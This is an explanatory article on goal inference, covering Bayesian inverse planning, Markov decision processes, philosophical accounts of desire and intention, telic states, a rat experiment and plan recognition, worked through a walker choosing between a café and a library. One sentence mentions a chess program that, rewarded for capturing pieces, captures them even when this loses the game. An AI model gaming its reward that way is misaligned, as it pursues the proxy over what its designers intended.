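# Inferring an agent's current goals from its actions and the states it prefers

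## What an observer sees and what a goal adds

Goal inference is the task of using an agent's actions to work out what it is trying to bring about. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Nobody can observe a goal directly, and several goals usually fit the same record of behaviour. Cognitive scientists study the task because people perform it constantly and with little effort. Computer scientists study it because they would like to build machines that can infer people's goals, and to work out what goals machines themselves have.

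*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking along a street, then stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. She may be an erratic walker, still bound for her original destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. The paper builds a model around each explanation. All three fit her movements so far, but they predict different movements next. An erratic walker should soon turn round again, while a woman who had changed her mind or finished an errand should keep running.

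A goal adds that forecast to the bare movements, even for circumstances in which the observer has never seen the agent. If the woman is running for a train and a van blocks the pavement, she will go round it. Infants seem to reason this way before they can talk. In the experiments that Baker and colleagues review, six-month-old babies treated simple human movements as aimed at something, and babies between six and twelve months did the same with two-dimensional shapes moving on a screen. When they had information about any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, they could infer what the third was likely to be.

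### States, actions, policies and rewards

A *state* is a description of everything about the situation that the model represents. For someone crossing a town, it might be just her position. An *action* is anything the agent can choose to do in a state, such as stepping north. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the agent passes through and the actions it takes in them.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future (the Markov property). This matters for goal inference because position alone is not always enough. The woman with the letter stands on the same patch of pavement just before and just after she posts it, but what she would gain by walking on has changed. To represent her errand, a modeller has to add to the state whether she has posted the letter.

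A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, including states the agent never enters. Observers see only trajectories, which leave many policies possible. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares with four actions per square, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰, that pick one definite action everywhere, by the count in section 12.5, *Decision Processes*, of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Seeing the agent take one step from each of five different squares settles the action on those squares and leaves 4⁹⁵ possible policies. If an observer also knows the destination and assumes that the agent heads there efficiently, they can work out the action on every other square, except where equally short routes begin with different actions.

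A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the modeller treats the agent as maximising the sum of those numbers over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* hypothesises that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a number. The chapter supports this mostly with examples, such as a robot that receives −1 for every moment it spends in a maze and so learns to leave quickly.

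A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the dynamics, and a reward function. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the expected immediate reward for that move. One can model an agent with a goal by adding a stopping state, which the agent never leaves once it enters, and a reward for entering it.

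Because the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, a single action can be poor evidence of what it enjoys at that moment. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with Sam, who chooses each weekend between a party and a rest. The party gives Sam more immediate reward than the rest, whether Sam is healthy (10 against 7) or sick (2 against 0). But when sick, Sam has a 50% chance of recovering after a rest and only a 10% chance after a party. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.8 per week, Sam does best to party when healthy and rest when sick. An observer who saw Sam only on sick weekends, and assumed that Sam always picks the more enjoyable option, would wrongly conclude that Sam dislikes parties.

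A *preference* is a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", which can cover outcomes the agent has no power to choose, such as which lottery prize it wins. Goals are coarser than preferences. The same AI textbook, in section 1.5, *Agent Design Space*, describes a robot whose goal is to get Sam coffee, and any final state in which Sam has coffee satisfies that goal. Sam's own preferences are more detailed. Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea, and will put up with more mess if the coffee is exceptionally good. The *current goal* is the goal guiding the agent's action at the moment of asking, and it may differ from the goal of a few steps earlier.

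### From behaviour back to goals

Reading a goal from behaviour means reasoning from an effect to its cause, and Bayes' rule is the standard tool for that. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The *prior* P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before we see the evidence. The *likelihood* P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* P(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The denominator P(e) does not depend on the hypothesis, so we can ignore it if we only want to compare hypotheses (textbook section 8.1, *Probability*).

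The rule earns its keep because one direction is usually much easier to estimate than the other. A doctor can say how often a disease produces a certain symptom more readily than how often the symptom indicates the disease, since the second figure depends on how common the disease is in that clinic or town. With goals it is similar. How would a person walk if she were heading for the station? Most people can answer that without having studied her at all. Baker and colleagues therefore write the rule as

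P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For the likelihood they use a planner that favours efficient routes but sometimes strays from them (through a formula called the softmax choice rule). Planning runs from a goal to actions, so they call the reverse inference *inverse planning*. Its close relative, *inverse reinforcement learning*, recovers a reward function from behaviour.

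To apply the rule to the woman in the street with invented numbers, suppose the observer's prior is 0.8 that she is walking erratically to an unchanged destination, 0.1 that she has changed her mind and 0.1 that she has finished an errand. Suppose also that she would turn and run back at that moment with probability 0.02 in the first case and 0.4 in each of the others. Multiplying the prior for each case by the probability of the movement in that case gives 0.016, 0.04 and 0.04, and dividing these by their sum gives about 17%, 42% and 42%. If there is a letterbox where she stopped, the prior might instead be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the same movements would give about 7%, 23% and 70%.

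Her running made erratic walking a much less likely explanation, but it didn't help distinguish a change of mind from an errand, because she was equally likely to run in either case. Only the letterbox distinguished them, and it is a fact about the street rather than her behaviour. The rule also requires the observer to condition on everything observed. Someone who remembers only the turn, and forgets how purposefully she was walking beforehand, may reach a different posterior.

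### A walker between a café and a library

Exact calculation is possible in a smaller world. A walker starts at (0,0) on a grid without walls, where (x,y) means x squares east and y squares north of her start. At each move she steps one square north, south, east or west, and always lands where she intends. There is a café at (5,2) and a library at (−3,5).

She also knows the layout. Baker and colleagues make the same simplification in their experiments, where the agent can see all of its surroundings and so cannot be wrong about them. Real agents can be mistaken. If a man hurries towards a shop that closed an hour ago, an observer who overlooks his false belief that it is open will have trouble inferring his goal.

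The walker steps east, east, north, west, west.

| Moves made | Latest step | Position | Steps from café | Steps from library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0,0) | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | east | (1,0) | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | east | (2,0) | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | north | (2,1) | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | west | (1,1) | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | west | (0,1) | 6 | 7 |

All three of her steps have brought her closer to the café, and the step north has also brought her closer to the library. She therefore probably wants to go to the café, but it is less clear how sure an observer should be, or how much that should depend on what the observer knew about her beforehand.

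After five steps the question is harder. She is one square north of where she began, which she could have reached in one move, and one step nearer to each building. Each explanation for the woman in the street has a counterpart here. She may be a careless walker who still wants coffee. She may have given up on the café at (2,1) and set off for the library. There may have been something at (2,1) that is missing from the observer's map. Or she may want to visit both places and not have settled on an order.

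### Who needs the answer, and to which question

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) point out in *Help or Hinder* that everyday social life depends heavily on quick judgements about other people's goals. They note that even young infants can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box.

Designers of robots and software assistants need ways to infer users' goals because few users give complete instructions. In a restaurant kitchen that Baker and colleagues describe, sending a cook for two raw eggs helps equally with making a frittata or a soufflé. A robot helping with the next step would have to work out which dish the kitchen was making, preferably without asking.

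Researchers who study AI systems may know exactly which reward they used in training and still not know what the trained system pursues. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them even when doing so loses the game. But for much of an ordinary game, its moves could look very similar to those of a program that plays to win.

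The question "What does she want?" can be about what the walker is after now, what she prefers in general, or what would be good for her. Baker and colleagues separate current goals from general preferences by how long they last, since preferences apply across situations and goals arise anew in each one. The walker may generally prefer libraries to cafés but be heading for coffee this morning because she slept badly. An observer can therefore use her general preferences to help set the prior for her current goal, which is itself weak evidence about those preferences.

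Mentalists and functionalists disagree about whether a machine can have preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, which machines lack, though an observer may be able to interpret a machine's behaviour as choice according to a ranking. Functionalists identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour, so they hold that machines can have them. The calculations are the same on both views, but the views differ on whether a successful inference identifies a preference or only gives a compact description of what the machine does.

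Goal inference does not address what would be good for the agent. People sometimes want things out of ignorance or have self-defeating wishes. They also act for the sake of other people, out of a sense of justice, or to keep up a tradition, and these actions need not make their own lives go better. Some philosophers propose using the preferences a person would have after careful deliberation with full information, but according to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work those out from her actual preferences and circumstances. The encyclopedia also expresses doubt that preferences can be closely tied to both welfare and choice. Goal inference depends on their being tied to choice. If the walker has already had three coffees today, a fourth may do her no good, but she may still be on her way to buy it.

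## A goal as a preferred state that actions achieve

The simplest account of what makes coffee the walker's goal comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions. Section 6.1.4, *Initial States and Goals*, of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an *achievement goal* as a proposition that must be true in the final state of a plan. A *maintenance goal* must be true in every state the agent passes through, and a *transient goal* must be true somewhere along the way. A *resource goal* is to use as little of something as possible. The walker could have all four at once if she wants to end up in the café, stay off the road throughout, post a letter on the way and take as few steps as she can.

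In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) write such goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. An achievement goal is written ◇φ, which means that φ holds at some point, and a maintenance goal is written □φ, which means that φ always holds. Because ◇φ doesn't require φ still to hold at the end, it also covers the textbook's transient goals. The notation can also express goals that have no everyday name. For example, a gardener who waters a flower bed whenever it dries out has the goal □(¬φ → ◇φ), where φ is "the bed is moist".

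The textbook's definition is enough for a planning program because someone gives the program its goal. An observer has to infer the goal from the final state, in which many propositions are true. If the walker ends at (5,2), she is in the café, but she is also under a roof, five squares east of where she started and slightly tired. If she slips on ice and lands in a hedge, her final state includes being in a hedge, even though she didn't intend it.

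### Adding preference and cost

We can drop the hedge by requiring the final state to rank above the other states she could have reached, after accounting for what she gives up to reach each one. Let v(s) be the value she puts on ending in state s, and c(s) the least she must give up to get there. Then s can be her goal only if v(s) − c(s) is higher than for any other state within reach, including the one she is already in.

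Suppose she values the café at 9.5 and the library at 10, and each step she walks subtracts 1. The café is seven steps away and the library eight, so the café is worth 2.5 after the walk and the library 2. She goes to the café, even though she would choose the library if she didn't have to walk to either. So her goal need not be the outcome she likes best.

This clause rules out unlucky accidents but not lucky ones. In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon describe Pat, who wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store without knowing that Chris is shopping there. Pat's driving helped bring about a meeting that Pat wanted, but nobody would call the drive an attempt to meet Chris.

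Foreseen side effects are also a problem. If the lane to the café is muddy, the walker's final state includes both coffee and muddy shoes, and she prefers that combination to everything else she could have had. Since a state is a complete description, we can't tell from her ranking of whole states that she was walking for the coffee and only putting up with the mud.

### Adding what the agent would have done

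A counterfactual clause handles both cases by requiring that the agent would have taken another path to the same goal if something had blocked her path. If roadworks had closed the road to that grocery store, Pat would have driven to a different store, not to wherever Chris was. If a gate had closed the muddy lane, the walker would have taken a paved street and arrived at the café with clean shoes.

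But some side effects come with every route. Whichever way the walker goes, she ends up under the café's roof. To tell whether the roof or the coffee is her goal, we have to imagine changing the destination. She would still have come if the café had been serving from an outdoor hatch, but not if it had run out of coffee. So we need to add to the clause that she would not have taken the path if she had thought it no longer led to the goal.

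The clause also has to allow for the effort of reaching a goal. The walker has 21 seven-step routes to the café, because she can place her two northward steps anywhere among the seven. All of them enter the café from (5,1) or (4,2). If roadworks close (5,1), 15 of the routes remain and her walk is no longer than before. If they close both squares, her shortest route goes round the back of the café and takes nine steps. Subtracting the effort of walking then leaves the café worth only 0.5, so she goes to the library instead, even though the café was her goal before the roadworks.

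We can repair this by counting only detours that reduce the value she gets by less than the goal's lead over her next best option. With the numbers above, the lead is 0.5 and she won't take even one extra step. Detours on this grid always add an even number of steps, so if she valued the café at 14, the lead would be 5 and she would accept two or four extra steps, but not six. How far people will go out of their way is therefore a rough guide to how much a goal matters to them compared with their alternatives.

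It is also unclear what counts as "the same goal". In Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting what you want* (2019), Millie is eating a cookie and wants to drink milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled and she leaves it alone. They reason that people are disposed to satisfy their desires, so if any milk would satisfy hers, she would be disposed to drink this milk. She isn't, so they conclude that only certain kinds of milk would satisfy her desire.

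Millie can truthfully say both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk. One could object that she was speaking loosely and only ever wanted fresh milk. The reply is that she has nothing to take back, unlike a woman who says she lives in Paris but lives just outside the city limits, who must withdraw her claim when corrected. Either way, an observer who sees Millie refuse the spoiled milk should conclude that "milk" was too coarse a description of her goal, not that milk had nothing to do with it.

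### Interruptions, failures and false beliefs

Suppose the walker's phone rings at (2,1), and she sits down on a bench to talk and never resumes her walk. Her trajectory ends at the bench, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the goal hold in the final state. The requirement also isn't met if she reaches the café and finds the coffee machine broken. In both cases she had a goal and didn't achieve it.

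Hobbs and Gordon define *trying* to achieve a goal as carrying out one of its subgoals because it is a subgoal. An agent succeeds if her trying causes the goal to come about, and fails if she tries and it does not come about. A goal can also come about by luck. They imagine a student who studies for a final exam, scores zero, and passes the course anyway because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. The student wanted to pass and did, but Hobbs and Gordon would not say that the student succeeded. An agent can have a goal that never comes about, but achieving it requires the right causal link between her actions and the outcome.

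False beliefs are a more serious problem because they can make the counterfactual clause pick out the wrong goal. Suppose the café moved last week and there is now a laundrette at (5,2), but the walker hasn't heard. She heads to the laundrette, and if something blocked her path, she would take another path there. An observer who applied the clause to the real map would wrongly conclude that the laundrette was her goal. The clause can also rule out the right goal, because a walker who doesn't know about the route round the back may go home when the roadworks stop her.

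We can avoid both mistakes by asking where her actions would lead if her beliefs were true. Hobbs and Gordon make a similar change to the rule that someone who wants an effect also wants its cause. In their revised version, she only has to believe that one causes the other. If a man flips a switch that he wrongly believes is connected to the lamp, flipping it is still a subgoal of having light.

With these repairs, G is an agent's current goal if three things are true:

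- She acts as she does because she believes it will help to bring G about.
- She prefers the result she expects, with costs counted, to anything else she thinks she could get.
- She would switch to another route she knew of if she came to think that this one would not lead to G, provided that the extra cost was less than G's lead over her next best option.

The price of the repairs is that the observer now has to work out what the agent believes as well as what she wants.

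### Goals without an end state

Somebody who dances for an hour in her kitchen finishes in nearly the same state as she started. If we look only at final states, sitting down would have been better, since it takes less effort. Staying healthy is a goal about states, but it concerns all of them, and the last is no more important than the rest.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define goals over *progressions*, which include both the states a system passes through and the actions that connect them. An agent's goal is a set of progressions that she prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Staying healthy is a maintenance goal, while dancing is a *perform goal*, the goal of carrying out certain actions. Both differ from mere hopes about how things will go because they require effort.

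One can also keep the final-state definition by including more in the state, as with the woman and her letter. If the state records whether she has danced for an hour, then having danced can be a final state. But the number of states grows quickly. A walker who wants to visit ten places in any order needs ten yes-or-no entries, which turns each square of the map into 1,024 states. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) raises this problem for an animal that must visit several locations within set time intervals to get food. There, the state also needs a timer for each interval.

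### Desire as a disposition to act

The repaired definition is close to the dispositional account of desire in philosophy. Stalnaker (1984) gave a well-known version in *Inquiry*, on which to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce P if one's beliefs were true. The walker heading for the laundrette fits this account well, since her steps would get her coffee if she were right about the map.

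The reference to beliefs also helps with a simpler problem. If desiring something only meant being disposed to bring it about, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out. But some counterexamples remain even when beliefs are included. The encyclopedia cites Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who doesn't desire to double fault, but believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so, and is so nervous that he becomes disposed to serve that way. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) relays another objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A demon puts a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. He has the disposition, but it is odd to say that he wants the radios on.

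The counterfactual clause gets these cases mostly right. The tennis player would not look for another way to lose the point if his coach made that serve impossible, and nothing in the story suggests that Radioman would cross a room to find a radio. But the demon could install a better chip that made Radioman hunt for radios, buy batteries and get round locked doors. Some philosophers would still deny that he desired to turn radios on, because they link desire to pleasure or to a thing seeming good. But someone could predict his actions very well by treating turning radios on as his goal.

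Other desires seem to come with no disposition to act. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, discusses a parent who wants her child to pass her exams without help. If the parent acts on this desire, she defeats it. Defenders of the dispositional account can reply that such attitudes are wishes, or that the disposition exists but sensible people don't act on it. The dispute matters less for goals, which are by definition things an agent acts for. But someone who observes only actions will miss some of what people care about. Refraining from helping is some evidence of the parent's desire, but a parent who doesn't care behaves in much the same way.

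A bigger difficulty in identifying current goals is that a person has many dispositions at once. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a mango but can't be bothered to go shopping. She still desires one, because she would get it if it were more convenient. Similarly, the walker who is going to the café is still disposed to go to the library. The account explains how she can desire both, but not what makes the café her current goal.

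### Intention as a goal the agent keeps

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, add the choice of a goal and the conditions under which an agent may drop it. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that p if she has the goal that p be true, believes that p is not true now, and will not give up the goal until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be. An intention is a special kind of persistent goal. Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that this lets them define intention in terms of belief and goal instead of adding it as another basic attitude.

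The dropping conditions give another way to separate intended results from side effects. While the walker believes that the only way to the café is muddy, every future she has chosen includes muddy shoes. If she learns of a paved street, she will stop expecting muddy shoes and won't try to get them, even though she doesn't believe that her shoes are already muddy or that they never will be. Neither dropping condition is met, so muddy shoes were never a persistent goal. But if she learns that the café has moved, she will look for the new address, because she still has the goal of getting there.

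Commitment to a goal also gives the observer more evidence to look for. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in lecture notes on practical reasoning, list a tendency to try again after failure among the roles of intention. A walker who finds the café's front door locked and goes round to the side gives better evidence of her goal than one who walks straight in. Similarly, in Gollwitzer and Brandstatter's psychology paper *Implementation Intentions* (1997), a person who forms the intention "I intend to achieve x", where x is a desired end state, comes to feel committed to achieving it.

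*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* describes two kinds of commitment in Cohen and Levesque's theory. An agent with *fanatical* commitment gives up a goal only when it thinks the goal is achieved or unachievable, while an agent with *relativized* commitment may also give it up when some further condition changes. If the walker is going to the café to meet a friend and the friend cancels, a fanatical walker would keep going, since the café is still there and she hasn't reached it. Most people would turn back. Someone who sees the walker turn back at (2,1) can therefore infer that the café is impossible to reach, or that she thinks so, only by assuming that her commitment is fanatical.

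Creel also reports several technical faults that Munindar Singh found in the theory. An agent must believe that the object of a persistent goal is currently false, so she cannot intend to repeat an action she has just completed. One of the theory's theorems also implies that, under certain conditions, her persistent goals come about even if she doesn't try to achieve them. Creel adds an operator for expectations to deal with such problems. He also notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designing artificial agents, not as a logic for agents to use in reasoning about one another's minds. An observer who uses it to reason about an agent's mind is assuming that the agent meets the specification.

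Van Riemsdijk and colleagues offer a simpler way to single out the current goal. In their scheme, an agent adopts a goal, may suspend it while she pursues another, activates it when she is ready to act on it, and eventually drops it. If the walker had adopted the goals of getting coffee and visiting the library, but only the coffee goal was active, a single walk would reveal that goal and perhaps nothing about the suspended one.

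### Telic states

All these definitions first describe the world and then specify which parts of it the agent prefers. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) reverses this order. It defines a goal as a preference ranking over probability distributions of *experiences*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. For a given goal, A ⪰ B means that the agent likes distribution A at least as much as distribution B. If B ⪰ A also holds, the two are equivalent for that goal. A *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, end or purpose) is the class of all distributions that are equivalent to one another.

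The 2025 paper by Amir and colleagues illustrates this with six routes from home to a park. If you only want to reach the park, the routes are interchangeable and form one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the same routes split into two telic states, because it now matters whether they pass your favourite café.

A telic state therefore differs from an ordinary state, which completely describes a situation. Amir and colleagues use "goal" for something closer to what most writers call a preference, since it ranks all experiences. But their definition also covers goals with no end state. For example, a dancer can prefer experiences in which certain movements follow certain beats, regardless of where she is standing when the music stops. The paper shows how to score experiences by counting such transitions.

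It also measures how far an agent's current policy is from a telic state. This *telic distance* is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between any distribution in the telic state and the one the policy produces. If the distance is R, the chance that N experiences will happen to look as though they came from that telic state shrinks roughly as e^(−NR). For example, if the walker goes to the café on half of all mornings, at random, and the telic state is "café on at least 80% of mornings", then R is about 0.19. Over 30 mornings, the formula gives a chance of about 0.3%, and the exact figure is about 0.07%. She would almost certainly have to change her policy to reach the telic state.

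Amir and colleagues applied the framework to existing data from rats. On each trial, a rat smelled an odour at a central port and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water. One odour meant that the liquid would be available in the left well, another in the right well, and a third in either well. In each block of trials, one well was better because it gave either more liquid or a shorter wait. The better well changed between blocks without any signal to the rat.

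They assumed that each rat's goal had the form

g(h) = [β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left)] / N,

where h is an experience of length N, and the brackets contain counts of big and small amounts, short and long delays, and right and left pokes. For each rat they chose the weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ that gave its actual behaviour the highest total score, while keeping β₁² + β₂² + β₃² = 1. They compared the results with simulated rats that received the same odours and payoffs but chose left or right at random.

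The real rats had significantly larger weights on amount and delay than the simulated ones. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, an earlier workshop version, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) found no such difference for right versus left. The real rats' behaviour also scored higher under their fitted weights than the simulated behaviour did under its own (p < 10⁻⁴). This advantage disappeared with randomly drawn weights.

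These results fit the idea that the rats wanted more sugar water sooner, but the fitting method treats whatever a rat got more of as its goal. The score is a weighted sum, so the weights that maximise it are the average differences, rescaled. A rat with an average surplus of 0.3 for big amounts, 0.4 for short delays and zero for right pokes gets weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Comparing the rats with random choosers helps to rule out surpluses that arise by chance, but the method doesn't model effort, beliefs or alternative routes. Just after the better well changes, a rat that keeps poking the old one may be mistaken about where the good liquid is, and its error lowers the inferred preference for good liquid.

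Reaction times are a more independent check, because Amir and colleagues did not use them to fit the weights. The 2024 paper plots them for one rat, and they were significantly correlated with its telic state but not consistently related to the trial number. However, the telic state in this analysis is a running average of how well things have been going for the rat, which could itself affect the rat's speed.

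## Computing the most probable goal from a trajectory

To work out how likely the walker's steps would be if she wanted coffee, an observer has to assume something about how people pursue goals. Most methods assume that an agent tends to reach its goal in the way that takes the least effort, given its surroundings. This is called the *principle of efficient action*. Two experiments tested whether infants make the same assumption.

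### What infants expect

Psychologists can't ask babies what they expect, so they use habituation. They show a baby the same event repeatedly until the baby loses interest, then change something. If babies look longer at one changed event than at another, the researchers conclude that it surprised them more.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier and showed two new animations, one in which the small circle jumped exactly as before and one in which it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which no longer served any purpose. If they had only memorised the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. A comparison group that had first watched the same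 jump with the barrier out of the way did not look longer at the jump.

In an experiment Amanda Woodward published in 1998, an actor repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and the toys then swapped places. Infants' interest revived when the actor reached to the same place for the other toy, but not when she reached to the other place for the same toy (summarised in Feiman, Carey and Cushman, 2015). So the infants seem to have expected her to keep her goal and change her movement, much as infants expected the circle to take a new route once the barrier was gone.

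Neither experiment shows that infants think about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that children begin by explaining actions by where they lead, and later extend these explanations to include mental states. For example, "to get to the other side" explains why the chicken crossed the road by where the crossing led, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, mentions a rival proposal that infants rely on cues in the motion itself. The barrier experiment is hard to explain this way, because both groups saw the same jump and only the position of the barrier differed.

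The calculations below also leave minds out, and take it for granted that the walker's beliefs about the map are true.

### The softmax choice rule

People don't always take the cheapest route, and an observer who ruled out every goal that failed to fit perfectly would often have none left. The *softmax choice rule* makes inefficient actions unlikely instead of impossible:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

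- P(a | s, g) is the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s.
- Q_g(s, a) is the value of that action for that goal. Here it is minus the total cost of taking the action and then following the cheapest route to g.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- Σ_a′ means adding up over every action a′ available in s, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.
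- β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never takes a worse action.

Baker and colleagues point out that a high β fits a direct path very well and a wandering path very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well.

To get the posterior for a goal, the observer multiplies its prior by the probability of each action in turn:

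P(g | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) ∝ P(g) × P(a₀ | s₀, g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × …

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, s₁ the state it leads to, and so on. After doing this for every goal, the observer divides each result by the sum of all the results.

### The walker, step by step

Let each of the walker's steps cost 1, and let β be (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55. At every square she passes through, two of her four possible steps bring her closer to the café and two take her further away. A step away adds 2 to the cost of her route because she has to undo it. Each step closer is therefore exp(2β) = 3 times as likely as each step away. The probabilities are 3/8 for each step closer and 1/8 for each step away. The same holds for the library.

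| Step | Probability if she wants the café | Probability if she wants the library | Posterior for the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0.50 |
| east | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| east | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.90 |
| north | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.90 |
| west | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.75 |
| west | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.50 |

After three steps, the observer can be 90% sure that she wants coffee. The step north made no difference because it was equally likely under both goals. To predict the fourth step, the observer averages each step's probability over the goals, weighting each goal by its posterior. A step east has probability 0.9 × 3/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.35, and a step west has probability 0.15, so her turn at (2,1) is unlikely under this model but not very surprising.

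After five steps, the model gives the library and the café equal probability, 0.50 each. But her last two steps took her towards the library and away from the café, and most people watching would say she is now walking to the library. The model assumes that one goal guided all five steps, so it gives her two recent steps west no more weight than two earlier steps east. On this part of the grid, the order of her steps doesn't matter. A single step north from where she started would also have given 0.50.

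After all five steps, the two likelihoods are equal whatever β is, because three of the steps brought her closer to the café and three brought her closer to the library. With a different prior, the probability of the café still rises and then returns to its starting value. An observer who knew that she goes to the library on four mornings out of five would give the café a probability of 0.20 at the start, 0.69 after three steps and 0.20 again after five.

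The posterior also doesn't show how poorly both goals fit. Her exact path has a probability of about 0.0008 under either goal, but 1/1,024, or about 0.0010, if she picked each direction at random. Random movement therefore explains her path slightly better than a fixed goal of reaching either building. The obvious fix is to let her goal change on the way, an approach that Baker and colleagues tested against human judgements.

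### Planning in reverse

Q was easy to find here because an observer can count squares. If there are walls to avoid, keys to collect or parcels to deliver, the observer has to solve a planning problem for each goal. The softmax rule also needs a value for each action in every state the agent passes through. The observer usually computes these values by solving the problem for all states at once, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

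Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used planning programs, which search for one good plan at a time. Their method keeps a goal as a candidate if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the observed order. The plan can contain other actions in between, so the observer doesn't have to see every action.

In one example, an agent is restacking a pile of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick up T again. Only "tray" can be spelled in 14 moves that include those three, so a perfectly efficient agent must be building "tray".

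The walker isn't perfectly efficient. Her first three steps lie on a seven-step route to the café, so the observer keeps the café as a possible goal and rules out the library. When she then steps west, the observer rules out the café too, which leaves no candidates for her goal.

The next year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with a probability. For each goal G and observed actions O, they run a planner twice. One run finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions. The other finds c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between them is

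Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O),

and the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

If the agent can reach the goal equally efficiently with or without the observed actions, the likelihood is 1/2. It falls towards 0 as including those actions makes the plan less efficient, and rises towards 1 as avoiding them does.

The shortest route to the café takes seven steps whether or not it includes the walker's first three steps, so the likelihood of those steps given the café is 1/2. The shortest route to the library takes 12 steps with them and eight without, which gives a likelihood of 1/10 with the same β as before. With equal priors, the probability of the café is 0.83, a little below the softmax figure of 0.90. It falls to 0.71 after the fourth step and 0.50 after the fifth, so this method also ends with the two goals equally probable.

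Comparing against plans that avoid the observations matters even when the agent is efficient. In another of the pair's examples, an agent's first step is north, and its three possible goals are straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right. The step lies on a shortest route to each goal. An agent heading for either side goal could have stepped sideways first without lengthening its route, but a sideways step would have added two steps for an agent heading straight ahead. With the same β, the likelihood is 3/4 for the goal straight ahead and 1/2 for each of the others. With equal priors, the goals' posterior probabilities are 43%, 29% and 29%.

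The formula uses only the cost of the best plan of each kind, not the number of such plans. Of the 21 shortest routes from the walker's start to the café, only four begin east, east, north. If she chose among the 21 at random, she would take those first steps with a probability of 19%, but the formula gives 50%. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ in cost.

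The tests covered six kinds of problem, with 15 cases for each condition. In one kind, the agent stacked blocks to spell one of 20 possible words. Given 10% of the agent's moves, a planner that always finds an optimal plan ranked the true word top in every case, but on average six words shared the top rank. With all the moves, the average was 1.13. Each case took between 20 and 35 minutes because the planner had to solve 40 planning problems. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but even with all the moves it ranked the true word top in only 73% of cases. The moves in these block-stacking cases came from optimal plans, which makes the goal easier to infer than it would be from most human behaviour.

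### Inferring a goal from a failed attempt

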